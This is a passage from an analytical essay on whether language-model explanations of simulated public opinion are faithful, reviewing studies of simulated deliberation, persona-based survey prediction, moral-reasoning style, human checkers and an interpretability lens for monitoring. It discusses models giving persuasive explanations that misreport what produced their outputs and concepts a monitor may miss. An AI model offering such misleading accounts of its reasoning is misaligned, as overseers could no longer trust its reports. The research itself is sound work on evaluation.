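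This is easiest to test in simulated deliberation, where a model plays a group of citizens who discuss a policy and then give their positions on it. The transcript serves as a very long stated explanation of those positions, and researchers can remove parts of it to see whether the positions change.

### Debates in which nobody hears anyone else

Jang and colleagues ran such debates with six models. Each agent, a simulated citizen, had a profile with an age, region, occupation and short life story. Each agent chose between two positions on a Korean policy question, such as whether the state should support families through tax benefits or cash. Six agents, three from each side, then talked for three rounds. In each round, an agent read everything said so far and added two to four sentences. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which position it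 was closer to.

Between 35 and 50 per cent of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The transcripts also looked like real deliberation. Two other models judged that agents responded to a specific earlier point in about 94 per cent of their turns by the last round, and that they nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

Jang and colleagues then repeated the debates as "sealed monologues". The same agents spoke the same number of times, but each saw only its own earlier turns. The results were nearly the same. On a question about housing, an average of 5.70 of the six agents favoured one position after debating, and 5.55 did so after the monologues. Over all the questions, the average difference was less than half an agent per room for five of the six models. When the researchers asked the agents again without any speeches,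 the rooms stayed close to an even split. So the agents' own speeches seem to have caused much of the shift in positions.

The starting positions of most groups also made little difference to where they ended up. With GPT-6-luna, six agents who at first all wanted the state to improve the school curriculum came to unanimously prefer expanding childcare instead.

For GPT-6-sol, the main model in the experiments, the model's picture of the people in the profiles probably explains more of the outcome than its own opinion does. When the researchers asked it without any profile whether climate spending should go first to flood and heat protection or to renewable energy, it chose protection 1 per cent of the time. With profiles, 97 per cent of its agents chose protection before debating, and nearly all did afterwards. The rooms generally moved towards whatever most agents with profiles had said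 beforehand. In the real survey, 70 per cent of Koreans chose protection.

The other speakers had some influence. For GPT-6-sol, the final count in a room differed by about a third of an agent more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from a question about stricter environmental penalties, the only one on which its agents were closely divided at the start.

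### The Shin-Kori poll

Comparing models with real people who deliberated is a harder test. In 2017, the panel in a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered a survey before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first survey. The agents read short summaries of the arguments on both sides and debated in 83 groups of six.

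The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
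| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Five of the models also had the wrong starting point. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, by as much as 28 percentage points, whereas the real panel's support rose slightly after its own information stage.

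The real panel's figures look flat partly because they exclude undecided people, who fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent of the panel. Across the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to about 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to about 39 per cent. Many undecided people therefore formed an opinion, and they split in roughly the same proportions as those who already had one. An explanation of the outcome would have to account for them, and one based on supporters and opponents persuading each other would mostly leave them out.

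When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so their mistakes did not come from lacking this information. Giving the reactors fictional names brought no model's results more than 2 points closer to the real panel's. A model can evidently state the correct outcome of a deliberation and still simulate a different one. This is a reason for the council to ask for a direct prediction as well as a simulation, although Jang and colleagues did not test which is more accurate for polls missing from the models' training data.

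In another version, the researchers told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. The final results came closer to the real panel's, mostly because agents adopted the side they were given. Of the agents that had leaned the other way, 88 to 100 per cent ended on the side in the prompt. A council that supplied residents' current opinions could get a similarly good match just because the model repeated them.

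### How a transcript can misreport persuasion

Jang and colleagues also tested how much the source of an argument matters. They showed each agent a statement against its current position and varied only the label giving the statement's source. When the label attributed the statement to the agent itself, as something it had just said, between 81 and 93 per cent of agents switched sides, depending on the model. For GPT-6-sol, the figure was 93 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when there was no label, 34 per cent when the label named an expert and 18 per cent when it named another participant.

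An agent's own words also had an effect in the policy debates. When the prompt for the first speech added one line stating the agent's position, the share of agents who later changed sides fell from about half to between 0 and 27 per cent, depending on the model. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, agents who had argued for an assigned side never switched. But when the researchers hid an agent's own speeches before asking for its view, 47 per cent switched. Hiding an ally's speeches made no difference. Jang and colleagues can't tell whether agents were persuading themselves, trying to be consistent, or treating their earlier words as an instruction.

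The monologues suggest that about as many agents would have changed sides without the debate. But when an agent says that Participant 2's point about childcare costs has convinced it and then changes sides, a reader will probably conclude that it would have kept its position if Participant 2 had said nothing. The agent's remark could still be accurate in a narrow sense, because Participant 2's argument might have changed its position in the debate even if, in the monologue, it would have written a similar argument itself and changed sides for that reason. Such a remark could help a council learn which arguments are persuasive, but would mislead it about whether it matters who attends.

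Discussion quality doesn't help to detect this, because rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others for giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points.

These experiments have several limits. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so there were no reasoning traces to examine, and models that reason before responding might influence each other more. The Shin-Kori agents knew only the age, sex, province, occupation and party of the people they represented. Their discussion was also much thinner than the real panel's three days with experts, moderators and time for questions, so a richer simulation might match the panel better. This objection applies less to the comparison between debates and monologues, which tests the same agents with and without an audience. That comparison shows that these transcripts can look persuasive even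 when persuasion by others explains little of the result, but it doesn't show that every simulated discussion is like this.

### Whether verdicts follow considerations

A different way to examine the reasons in a simulated discussion is to ask whether agents who share them also reach similar conclusions. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, does this with a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate how far they agree with a list of considerations, C, and rank some policy options, P, before and after the discussion. For each pair of participants i and j, the researcher calculates how closely their considerations correlate, and how closely their preferences do:

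DRI = 1 − (2/N) × sum over all N pairs of |r(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − r(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

DRI stands for Deliberative Reason Index. If two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 but their preferences only at 0.2, the gap is 0.6, and a group of those two people would score −0.2. A score of 1 means that people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about the considerations, even if they disagree sharply about both.

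In human assemblies, discussion raised the index by about 0.10 on average. In groups of five agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it rose by about 0.03, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The agents' discussions scored almost as well as human ones for respect and justification. But the agents started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, so they had few differences to resolve.

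Flechtner then gave agents more varied profiles, based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. In the human assemblies on the same topics, discussion increased agreement about preferences (by 0.104) more than agreement about considerations (by 0.077). Among the agents, agreement about considerations rose by 0.066 while agreement about preferences hardly changed. Flechtner concludes that the agents tend to adjust their considerations to match their preferences, which would be post-hoc rationalization.

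The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the agents may have conceded each other's points out of politeness while keeping their policy rankings. The experiment was also a pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models. Still, the result is a warning for the council. If simulated residents come to agree that clean air matters but their views of the charge stay the same, concern about clean air is a poor explanation of those views.

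### Predictions that follow the profile

In most predictions about a public, the model gets a profile and answers for the person it describes, without any simulated discussion. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, studied how much the profile determines such answers. They described each of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, from 28 countries, in 31 lines covering country, circumstances such as age and income, and 21 personal values. Two fairly small models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 questions about trust, politics, climate and other subjects as each person.

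Suchecki and Florès measured the effect of the profile on a common scale:

explained variation = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

R² is the share of the variation in a set of answers that a statistical model can predict from the profile. It was 0.19 for real people, so the profile didn't account for about four-fifths of the variation in their answers. It was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the figure for real people. The models gave something much closer to a standard answer for each profile, while real people with the same profile often disagree. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly restored only about 12 per cent of the missing variation.

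The answers also correlated only weakly with those of the individual respondents (0.28 and 0.26), while a simple statistical formula that used the same profiles and other people's answers reached 0.44.

The profile lines that most affected the predictions tended to be worded similarly to the question. When asked how responsible they felt for reducing climate change, GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents answered largely according to how much the profile said they cared about nature. That line accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 25 per cent among real people, for whom country was the best predictor. On whether the government should reduce income differences, a line about equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of the predictable variation for GPT-5-mini and 14 per cent for real people.

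By one measure, the models' answers reflected more cues than people's did. The predictable part of people's answers was spread over the equivalent of about six lines, and the predictable part of the models' answers over seven or eight. The models also relied on different lines than people did and followed them much more closely.

To test whether the lines caused the answers, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most important lines for each question from GPT-5-mini. About half of the explained variation disappeared, and about 53 per cent of answers changed, compared with about 30 per cent between two identical runs. The answers also became more concentrated, with the most common answer to each question rising from 45 to 55 per cent of responses on average.

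Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used counterfactual pairs for a similar purpose. They had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, then changed one line of the profile. Changing whether someone was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 between real people with different education. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06. So models don't always exaggerate the importance of demographics, at least for attitudes to work.

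Suppose the council gives a model profiles that include the line "cares about the environment", and the model predicts that those residents will support the weekend because the asthma figures will persuade them. The line in the profile may have produced the prediction without the model estimating how the residents would respond to the figures. The council could test this by removing the figures from the description of the weekend. If the prediction doesn't change, the residents' response to the figures is part of the model's explanation but didn't help produce the prediction.

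The council also affects the result by choosing what to include. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours lowered models' performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with known answers. A resident's favourite colour is unlikely to appear in an explanation of their views on congestion charges, even if that detail changed the prediction.

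### Reasons that the prompt asks for

Suchecki and Florès told the models to return only an answer, so their experiment shows what drove the answers but can't show whether the models would have explained them correctly. Other simulations ask for reasons, and the wording of the request can determine what sort of reasons the model gives.

In some debates, Jang and colleagues assigned each agent a side by a weighted random draw. The prompt told the agent its side and continued: "State the reasons supporting this position in 2-4 sentences." The reasons did not produce the position, because the draw took place before the agent wrote anything. But the speech reads as if a citizen had thought about the question and reached a view, and someone who saw only the transcript could not know about the draw.

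The wording of the council's own form could have the same effect. If the instruction is "Explain this resident's view using the profile", the model will cite age, income or values, even if the phrase "clean-air charge" produced the prediction. If the instruction is "List the arguments that will persuade this resident", the model will list arguments, even if it relied only on age. The instruction determines what kind of reasons the model gives, so citing the profile is not evidence that the model used it.

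The council could check by making both requests about the same residents in separate conversations. If the predictions agree but one explanation cites only retirement and the other only clean air, at least one of them is incomplete. Counterfactual pairs would help show which. If the predictions differ, the wording of the request affects them.

### The same high-minded reasons for everyone

Explanations of moral judgements have another common feature that may come from training. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case of stolen food. They classified over 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People in the lowest two stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those in the middle two to rules and what others expect, and those in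 the highest two to abstract principles such as universal rights.

The highest two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent of people's. Only 10 per cent of the models' responses were in the fourth stage, where about half of human responses fall. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Average scores for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism": models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that produces it in people.

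The stages measure the style of a justification, not whether it influenced the answer. Kasat and colleagues accept that determining its influence would require looking inside the models.

They also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of lower stages, and treat this mismatch as a failure of logic. The mismatch is weak evidence of that, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons and not their decisions. Someone can refuse to steal food because they fear prison or because they respect property rights.

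The numbers may also be unreliable, because Kasat and colleagues used language models as judges and did not check them against human readers. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, two models and two people scored the same 105 speeches for appeals to the common good. The models gave average scores of 1.21 and 1.48 out of 2, higher than the people's averages of 0.93 and 0.59, though the two people often disagreed with each other.

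Kasat and colleagues also report conflicting values for the divergence between models and people. One figure caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, where 0 means identical distributions, while another gives scores above 0.60 for every model. Their overall percentages imply a divergence of about 0.36, or 0.60 after taking the square root, as some software does. The large gap in the percentages doesn't depend on the divergence calculation, but comparisons between individual models might.

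The models were giving their own judgements, and they might write differently when describing other people. If they don't, the council will read that residents would be moved by fairness and a shared responsibility for public health, when many would say that rules should apply to everyone or that the buses are too slow. The council could compare the model's reasons with the ones residents gave at earlier public meetings, which is easier than finding out what drove the prediction.

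### People misreport their reasons too

Checking a model's account of residents' reasons against what residents say assumes that residents know why they hold their views. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they think what they do. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

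Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes what. This would explain why observers who only read a description of a situation often give the same reasons as the people who were in it. Language models learn from what people write, so a model could learn to predict the reasons residents will give very accurately without learning anything about what will change their minds.

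People can misreport moral opinions in a similar way. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published an experiment on what they call choice blindness. Participants rated how much they agreed with moral statements. When they turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. About 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

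Both experiments show that people can give sincere and sensible reasons that had little to do with their answers, but neither shows that people's reasons never matter. Shoppers might have noticed a hole in one of the stockings and rejected that pair for the reason they gave. Some participants in the moral survey may have noticed something odd and been too embarrassed to say so.

Suppose a model predicts residents' judgements accurately because it has learned what really influences them. If the residents hear the case for the charge last, and this makes them more likely to support it, a good predictor would take the order of speakers into account, and a faithful explanation would mention it. The residents would say they support the charge because of clean air. They might be offended by the suggestion that the order of speakers influenced them, but their objection would not show that the explanation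 is wrong.

In a milder example from the European survey, country was the best predictor of how responsible people felt for climate change, but few people would give their nationality as the reason. A model that mentioned how much someone cares about nature would sound more like that person, but would give that detail too much weight and country too little. Country is not necessarily the cause either, since it may only stand in for other influences, such as national news coverage.

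### Which explanation should the council want?

The council might mean several things when it asks why residents would support the charge, and all the answers in this table could be true at once.

| Question | Possible answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict support? | The residents resemble people who usually support such charges | Change the profiles and ask for the prediction again |
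| What will lead residents to support the charge? | They will hear the case for it last | Reverse the order of speakers for half of the groups |
| What reasons will residents give? | Clean air | Ask them at the end of the weekend |
| Which reasons would they still accept if they knew what had influenced them? | Clean air, but not the order of speakers | Tell them about the order and ask again |

The council needs to know why the model made the prediction to decide how far to trust it. A councillor preparing for a public meeting would get more use from the reasons residents will give. Someone organising the weekend should want to know what will actually influence the residents, especially if they would rather it didn't, because the organiser can then change the timetable.

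Reflective endorsement and Hewitt and colleagues' defence of deliberative polls both depend most on the last question in the table. If residents would withdraw their support on learning that the order of speakers had produced it, then a model that predicted a majority on Sunday evening was right about the poll but wrong about what residents would endorse on reflection. If they would keep their support and still cite clean air, the order may have influenced them without undermining their endorsement.

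So the council shouldn't reject an explanation just because residents would disown the causes it names. It may need that explanation to find out whether residents would still give their support after reflection. But the model's answer should separate what the model relied on, what it predicts will influence residents, and what it predicts they will say. If the answer combines these into one story about clean air, it can't be tested properly, because evidence that residents care about clean air will seem to confirm all of it.

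## What could a faithful explanation certify?

Suppose the council has tested the model's explanation and is satisfied that it is faithful. The model predicts that most residents would support the congestion charge after the weekend, and gives three reasons: about half of residents already reach the centre without driving, pollution outside the primary schools is above the legal limit, and people who see such figures usually give them a lot of weight. These reasons did produce the prediction. The council still has to decide how much it matters that the explanation is faithful.

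### Premises that the council can check

The council can check its own travel survey and the readings from its air monitors. If an engineer finds that the monitors are faulty and the air is within the limit, the council learns that the prediction was based partly on a mistake. It can correct the figure and ask the model again. If the explanation were unfaithful, the model might have relied on residents' ages instead, in which case correcting the pollution figure would not improve the prediction.

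A faithful explanation also helps the council notice when a prediction is out of date. If the bus company halves its service in the spring, fewer residents will be able to reach the centre without driving, and the council will know that this weakens one of the prediction's three grounds.

The explanation may be accurate about all three and still be incomplete. Counterfactual pairs can rule out only the factors that somebody thinks to test, such as churchgoing or the name of the scheme, and even then they can't rule out effects too small for the test to detect.

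### From testable predictions to untestable ones

The most ambitious use of a faithful explanation is to carry trust from predictions that people can check to predictions that they can't. The argument would go like this:

1. The model has a good track record on cases where people could check the result.
2. Its explanations in those cases faithfully describe the procedure it used.
3. Its explanations in the untestable cases are also faithful, and describe the same procedure.
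4. Whatever made the procedure work in the tested cases also holds in the untestable ones.
5. So its predictions in the untestable cases deserve similar trust.

A track record supports only the first step. Faithful explanations could supply the next two, because testing faithfulness doesn't require knowing the right answer. Nobody knows what people would endorse after two centuries of moral growth, but a researcher can still remove a consideration from the question and see whether the model's prediction changes.

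In an invented example, two models predict whether towns would support a congestion charge. One works out how easily residents could travel without a car, which is what determines support. The other counts residents under 40. The two procedures gave much the same answers in all the towns tested so far, because younger residents happened to live near good bus routes. The council then asks about towns where young people live on estates reachable only by car and retired people live beside the bus station. In these towns, the two procedures could give different answers.

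| Procedure | Right in tested towns | Right in the new towns |
|---|---|---|
| Works out how residents could travel without a car | 90% | 85% |
| Counts residents under 40 | 90% | 20% |

Someone who sees only the 90 per cent can't tell which model the council has. If both are equally likely, the council should expect its model to be right in 52.5 per cent of the new towns, barely better than a coin toss. A faithful explanation would raise that figure to 85 or lower it to 20, depending on the model. The council could also find out which model it has by holding about ten deliberative polls in the new towns, since one model would be right eight or nine times and the other about twice. The explanation is most useful where nobody can hold those polls.

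Real models do rely on shallow cues of this kind. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to have been family doctors. An assistant that has learned this coincidence instead of the patient's reason will recommend only family doctors, when it should recommend any doctor who explains things well.

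Their experiment creates such coincidences deliberately and then breaks them. A model reads between 5 and 40 examples of a user's choices between AI assistants. The user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that pursues justice and uses informal language. The test question then offers an assistant that avoids harm but is informal, and another that pursues justice but is formal. The deep value generalization rate is the share of test questions on which the model predicts that the user will follow the value and not the style:

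rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

The values came from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values, and the shallow features came from a list rated by crowdworkers. Ashkinaze and colleagues connect the deep values to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's second-order desires, the things people want to want after reflection. The experiment therefore bears more directly on reflective endorsement than most evidence on faithfulness does.

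The average rate across nine models was 0.30, and every model fell below the 0.5 that random choice would give. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and 40 examples helped no more than 5. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

Following the style isn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples fit both readings equally well and some people care a great deal about how an assistant writes to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and they call the perfect coincidence of value and style in their examples a worst case. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. But the experiment shows that a model can fit every example it has seen by picking up on something the user might not care about.

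When the models reasoned step by step, the rate dropped to 0.25. Their written reasoning often mentioned the shallow features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that mentioning them made them more influential. If the reasoning was faithful, it was also useful, because a reader who saw "this user prefers formal language" would have known to ask what happens when the formal assistant has the wrong values.

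Language models' success at forecasting public opinion may also be partly due to memory. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, proposes treating the choice of values for AI systems partly as a forecasting problem, and tests models on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about controversial subjects since 1972. On past surveys, the models beat standard statistical methods, including extending the earlier trend in a straight line. In forecasts from 2010 to 2024 on sixteen questions, their average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the last known figure. However, the models' training text could include survey results from the years after 2010.

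GPT-4o received past survey figures for the share of Americans who see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, which had risen from 11 per cent in 1973 to 57 per cent in 2018 and 62 per cent in 2021. It predicted 69 per cent for 2024, but the 2024 survey, which came out after GPT-4o's training, found about 55 per cent. If the share had kept rising at the same rate as between 2018 and 2021, it would have reached 67 per cent, so the forecast looks much like an extension of the trend.

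A model that extends the trend in public opinion and a model that uses the reasons people change their minds will make similar forecasts until the trend reverses. GPT-4o gave only a number, with no explanation, and one wrong forecast can't establish which method it used. The survey had also moved partly online after the pandemic, which might account for some of the fall. But with a faithful explanation such as "I continued the rise since 1990", a reader would have known to ask what could stop the rise.

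These forecasts are about what people will say in a later survey, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. People can become less reflective over time as well as more. So even if the forecasts always matched the survey, we would need the same kind of argument to show that they also predict reflective endorsement.

### What faithfulness leaves open

A faithful explanation doesn't support the fourth step of the argument, that whatever made the procedure work still holds in the new cases. A mercury thermometer may be accurate from 0 to 100°C, but it is useless at −50°C because mercury freezes at about −39°C. Someone who knows how the thermometer works can predict this failure only if they also know roughly when mercury freezes. Likewise, suppose a model faithfully reports that it estimates how much people would care about each consideration and adds up the results. This might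 work for predicting what people would endorse after a weekend of discussion, because the model has read what many present-day people care about. The model would use the same procedure to predict what people would endorse after two centuries of moral growth, but nobody could say where its estimates came from or whether they were accurate.

A faithfully reported premise can also be false. "Residents will support the charge because they trust the council" might be the model's real reason for predicting support, even if nobody in the town trusts the council. People can check premises like this one, which are about the present. But "people who understood the suffering of insects would give it great weight" is a premise about what people would conclude after reflection, and it is as hard to check as the prediction itself.

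The result may depend on the order in which people consider the evidence. Suppose the model predicts 58 per cent support if residents hear the health evidence before the evidence about local shops, and 44 per cent if they hear it afterwards. Each prediction could come with a faithful explanation. Together, they would show that "what residents would endorse after hearing both sides" has no single answer until somebody chooses an order. The council would find this useful to know, and could check by asking for a prediction for each order. Sensitivity to order in small cases would also count against Railton's argument from small steps to large ones.

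Some philosophers think that deep extrapolation has no single answer even in principle. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that Railton's fully informed self would need to know what each life open to a person is like from the inside in order to compare them. But part of what it is like to spend one's whole life in an Amish community is not knowing what many other lives are like, and someone who has lived those other lives can't have that experience. Living the lives one after another doesn't help, because each would affect how the next one felt. She might instead forget each life before living the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that this would give her one reliable point of view from which to compare them.

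Connie Rosati makes a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People take in information from a particular point of view, and their character affects what they can appreciate. Someone changed enough to appreciate every possible life might be so different that her preferences would have no obvious authority for the original person.

Both objections are strongest against comparisons of whole lives. They have little force against mild idealizations, since Lonnie needed only one fact about his own body, and residents can learn about air pollution without living as anyone else. A defender of deeper idealizations could stop requiring a single answer. The model would consider many versions of the person, who learn things in different orders and develop in different ways, and report only what nearly all of them endorse. It would treat everything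 else as undecided.

This reply seems right, but it might leave very little decided. A model could also make the simulated versions agree when real people wouldn't. Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens converged even without hearing one another. Agreement among a thousand simulated versions of Fred could come from facts about Fred or from the model itself. A faithful explanation could help distinguish the two if it showed that facts about Fred determined the result.

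Somebody also has to choose the process of reflection. Fred might want to reflect by travelling, arguing with friends or spending a year in a monastery, and he might reasonably object if a model chose for him and then announced what he really wanted. The model can state in its explanation which process it assumed, so that Fred can reject it. But even a faithful explanation doesn't show whether that process was right for him.

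### What three hundred clean tests show

So far, the council has assumed that the explanation in front of it is faithful. In practice, it would have to infer this from tests of other explanations by the same model. Suppose researchers test 300 explanations and find that none is unfaithful. If the true rate of unfaithful explanations is r, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is:

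(1 − r)³⁰⁰

If r is 1 per cent, this is about 0.049. So if the rate were 1 per cent or more, a clean result would occur at most about 5 per cent of the time, and researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 clean tests. At a rate of 1 per cent, twenty of every 2,000 explanations would still be unfaithful, and researchers would not know which ones.

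The bound also assumes that the test never misses an unfaithful explanation. If it misses half of them, 300 clean results are compatible with an unfaithfulness rate of about 2 per cent. If the 300 explanations concern only 15 towns, they may share the same flaws and amount to far fewer than 300 independent cases.

More importantly, the bound covers only cases like those in the sample. Three hundred explanations about transport charges give the council little evidence about explanations of religious schooling, and no evidence about explanations of what humankind would want in the distant future. Researchers could include such questions in the sample, but the sample would then have to resemble the questions people will really ask, which is hard to ensure when people have barely begun to ask models questions of this kind.

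### Can people check an explanation by reading it?

If tests are expensive, the council might instead have people read the explanations and look for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how well people do this with moral judgements. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers started with sound reasoning, left some of it intact, and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

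Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
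| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5 per cent of participants reported an error where there was none, some of the correct reports were probably luck. If the same share would have reported an error whatever they read, about 28 per cent noticed the missing step, compared with about 63 per cent for contradictions and 60 per cent for invented details.

Some participants may have noticed the gap but not considered it a "factual or logical error", or may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But participants knew from the question to look for errors, and ordinary readers get no such instruction.

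Participants' trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made errors harder to notice. Participants reported errors in 40.5 per cent of explanations that used such words and 47.0 per cent of those with neutral wording, but the confident wording hardly affected their agreement or trust. Park and colleagues note that they did not establish that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since participants looked for errors first and reporting one might have made them agree less.

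The missing steps in this experiment were gaps in an argument. An influence that a model doesn't mention is probably harder to spot, because it needn't leave a gap. An explanation that goes from clean air and fairness to support for the charge can be a complete argument even if churchgoing produced the prediction. So the 28 per cent probably overestimates how often the council would notice an unmentioned influence by reading explanations.

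This is a problem for treating explanations purely as arguments, because that relies on readers noticing when a selection of arguments is one-sided. A councillor who already favours the charge will probably trust the explanation on that basis alone, which is another reason to have opponents look for omissions. Park and colleagues suggest checking more closely when a user and a model disagree, though they haven't tested this.

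Another model checking the explanation would have similar trouble. Six models given a list of error types to look for caught between 30 and 68 per cent of the missing steps, and a larger share of contradictions. In one comparison, replacing a general question with the list of errors raised detection from 31 to 79 per cent, with false alarms on 20 per cent of sound explanations in both cases. Asking specifically about omissions caught 90 per cent but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

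Suppose 20 of every 100 explanations leave out something important. The checker with the list would flag about 16 of those 20, along with 16 of the 80 sound ones, so about half of its warnings would be right. The checker that looks only for omissions would flag 18 of the 20 and 40 of the sound ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right. That lower rate might be acceptable if a council officer has time to follow up 58 warnings.

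### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can see a model's internal activity don't have to rely on what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it goes on to mention them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

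1. At a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the activations in the final layer, at that point in the text and later.
2. They average the result over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix J for that layer. The averaging keeps effects that are common across contexts and removes those peculiar to one prompt.
3. They multiply the activations by J, and then use the model's own output matrix W to turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

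scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The "norm" function rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words give a rough list of the concepts the model could put into words at that moment.

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider", but "spider" appears on the list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

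The council's researchers could use this to refine a result from counterfactual pairs. If the sentence about churchgoing changes a prediction, the model might have inferred that churchgoers are older, or that they have a strong sense of community. If "old" appears on the list and replacing it with "young" undoes the effect, the inference about age is more likely to have caused the change. Researchers could also compare the concepts behind predictions about this year's weekend and about the distant future, to help show whether the model uses the same procedure for both. Nobody seems to have tried either on predictions of endorsement.

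A concept's appearance on the list doesn't show that the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared on the list whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model answer "French" and "Victor Hugo" in the first two tasks, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, using information that the replacement hadn't changed.

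Finding nothing on the list doesn't prove much either. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can bypass these concepts, and they don't claim that monitoring the concepts would catch every harmful plan. If a model has learned to associate retired residents with opposition to new charges, it might make that association as automatically as it continues a Spanish sentence. The association could then affect the prediction without "retired" appearing on the list.

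The lens also picks up only concepts that a single token can name, and doesn't show how they fit together. A list containing "fair", "charge" and "poor" might mean that the charge is fair to poor people or that it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models organise these concepts in ways the lens doesn't reveal.

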